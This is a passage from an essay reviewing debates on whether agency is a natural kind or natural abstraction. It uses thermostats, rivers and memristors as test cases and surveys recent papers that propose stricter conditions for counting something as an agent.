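In the discussion that followed, one participant listed about twenty entities and asked which were agents. Another replied that agents are an empirical cluster of things that share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets, and that there is probably no sharp definition. The respondent then classified the list "for fun". A nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog and the company Amazon were all agents. A thermostat was a very weak agent or not an agent at all, and evolution was not one. Treating the United Kingdom as an agent was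 sometimes useful, but treating a bacterium's membrane as one was unlikely to be, because its functions make sense only in the context of the whole cell. The same could be said of a liver. On this view, it is unsurprising that tests conflict over the thermostat, which the respondent also hesitated to classify.

Philosophers of science have a more exact version of this idea. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which applies it to general intelligence in machines, defines a homeostatic property cluster by three features:

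1. Its properties tend to occur together.
2. Causal mechanisms keep them together.
3. Its boundaries are fuzzy, and different members can have the properties in different forms and degrees.

Biological species are the standard example. Shared ancestry and reproduction keep the traits of a species together, but hybrids still fall between species.

The second feature is the hardest to establish for agency. One possible mechanism comes from Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which internal search is worthwhile only for a system that faces many different situations. If that is right, search should be common in animals and rare in thermostats, even though both use feedback. Tests for different properties would then agree about dogs and disagree about thermostats. Nothing designed or selected the river, so there is no reason to expect its stable end state to come with any of the other properties.

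Critics in the same discussion suspected that fuzzy edges meant a theory was missing. Linnaeus classified species long before Darwin explained where they came from, and anyone satisfied with the classification would not have known what was missing. One critic thought a better theory would replace the current one, in which ideal agents maximize expected utility, as Einstein's ideas of space and time replaced older ones. The post's author replied that there was no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and that different models might suit different aspects of agency. Another participant pointed out that a theory of limited agents should approach the theory of ideal ones as the limits are relaxed. The author agreed but noted that this doesn't show such a theory exists. Both sides relied mostly on their expectations about how science progresses.

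### Natural kinds and natural abstractions

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is, rather than the interests of the people who use it. One writer who denies that agency is a natural kind compares it to personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time. Similarly, once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be nothing left to discover about whether it is really an agent. The writer worries that people who think otherwise will mistake a simplified model, the perfect maximizer of utility, for the true nature of agency, and will then see human beings, with their conflicting impulses and habits, as defective agents.

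One critic replied that the argument might prove too much. If a natural kind only has to be a useful part of science, agency qualifies as well as many other concepts in biology do. The same critic added that the theory of utility belongs to the study of rationality, so its flaws don't count against agency. Another critic said that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that can move, sense its surroundings and handle things. The writer conceded that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, because our interests help determine which boundaries seem clear. After that concession, the two sides nearly agree about thermostats, since both accept that talk of agency is useful and has no sharp boundary.

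Natural abstractions offer a standard that depends less on human interests. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that most of the general concepts people use correspond to parts of the physical world that have short summaries, which contain everything about those parts that matters far away. For example, a room contains an enormous number of air molecules, but their effect on the house next door depends on little more than the temperature. If the hypothesis is true, very different minds should learn many of the same concepts.

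*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's concept will translate into another's. Roughly, the concept must be a summary that makes separate observations independent of each other once it is known, and that can be worked out from different parts of the evidence. Suppose an observer of THERMOSTAT doesn't know the setpoint but has temperature records from two days, taken after the room has settled. Either record reveals the setpoint. Once the observer knows it, the first day's record doesn't help predict the second day's, as long as nothing else connects them, so the setpoint meets both conditions.

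The outlet in RIVER also meets these conditions. An observer who doesn't know where the outlet is can find it by following the water once. After that, one journey gives no further information about where another will end. So the conditions identify the target of a system that settles down, but they don't show whether that target is a goal or just low ground.

*Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, a post that its author labels speculative, starts from the idea that high-level models of a complicated world save computation. The objects in these models often call for quite different strategies from those that work on their parts. Modelling something as an agent saves a huge amount of computation for Dennett's stockbroker but very little for a thermostat. If that saving is what makes agency a natural abstraction, then agency may be a natural way to describe brokers but not thermostats.

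A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that different cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though human brains are all built much alike. The competing definitions of agency could be an example. A participant in the conversation *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* answered a similar worry by saying that the world still limits which summaries work, even if observers choose what to keep track of. A weaker form of the natural abstraction hypothesis allows for some variation by predicting a small number of useful abstractions instead of a single correct one.

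Disagreement between tests of agency about borderline cases such as thermostats is poor evidence for or against agency being a natural abstraction, because both views predict it equally well. The tests should disagree about these cases if agency is a natural abstraction, just as biologists disagree about hybrids, and they should also disagree if it isn't.

Optimization power and MEG rank the bottle cap at opposite ends, so either agency isn't a single property that comes in degrees or at least one of these tests fails to measure it. The pattern could arise because agency is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, or because the word covers several distinct natural abstractions, such as having a stable target, correcting errors, searching and learning. To find out which, someone would have to run the tests on many ordinary systems and see whether high scores tend to go together,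 because five cases chosen for their difficulty can't show that.

### Stricter conditions that exclude the thermostat

Several recent proposals add a condition that the thermostat fails. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* requires a system's own past activity to change its rule for turning inputs into outputs. In the paper's simulations, a thermostat fails and a modified memristor passes. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received, and this one has an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity and baseline. The paper treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so the memristor need not be an agent. A river that erodes its bed seems to pass as well.

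The main difficulty is telling a change of rule from a change of state. An ordinary memristor's response also depends on its history, but the paper says the memristor's rule is fixed because the equations behind the response never change. The equations that adjust the other component's sensitivity and baseline never change either, so an observer who counts sensitivity and baseline as internal states will find a fixed rule there too. The paper rejects frame-dependence, but this part of its test seems to depend on a frame in the way Abel and colleagues describe.

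Another approach is to ask where a system's standards come from. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour. A user or designer gives the thermostat its function, whereas a cell's parts have functions because they help to maintain the cell that produces them. In their theory, agency begins when a system that maintains itself in this way also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures. A drawback is that a robot that doesn't produce and maintain its own parts seems not to count as an agent, however well it plans. They allow for exceptions, and they don't think that internal purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

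*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and, for its strictest notion, requires a system to set its own feedback error, the gap it acts to close. A thermostat fails because somebody else sets the dial. But a thermostat that lowered its own setpoint whenever the room had been empty for an hour would be setting the gap itself, although by a rule its designer wrote. Excluding it would require asking where the rule came from, and evolution and upbringing also do much to shape people's goals.

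*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* excludes the thermostat because it lacks a judgement of what matters, one of five elements the paper requires of every agent. The others are perception, intent, limits on what the system may do, and feedback. The framework suits the AI assistants it is meant for, which have to decide whether a message is worth an interruption. Establishing whether a worm or a firm makes such judgements would be much harder, and the paper reports no experiments.

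*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires deliberation, in which an agent uses a model of the world to compare possible actions. The ordinary thermostat fails this test, but the planning thermostat comes close to passing. The paper uses deliberation because philosophers usually assume it when they discuss free will and moral responsibility, and it accepts that different fields may need different notions of agency. The ordinary thermostat's failure is a good reason not to hold it morally responsible, but a biologist or an engineer may have good reasons to use a test that it passes.
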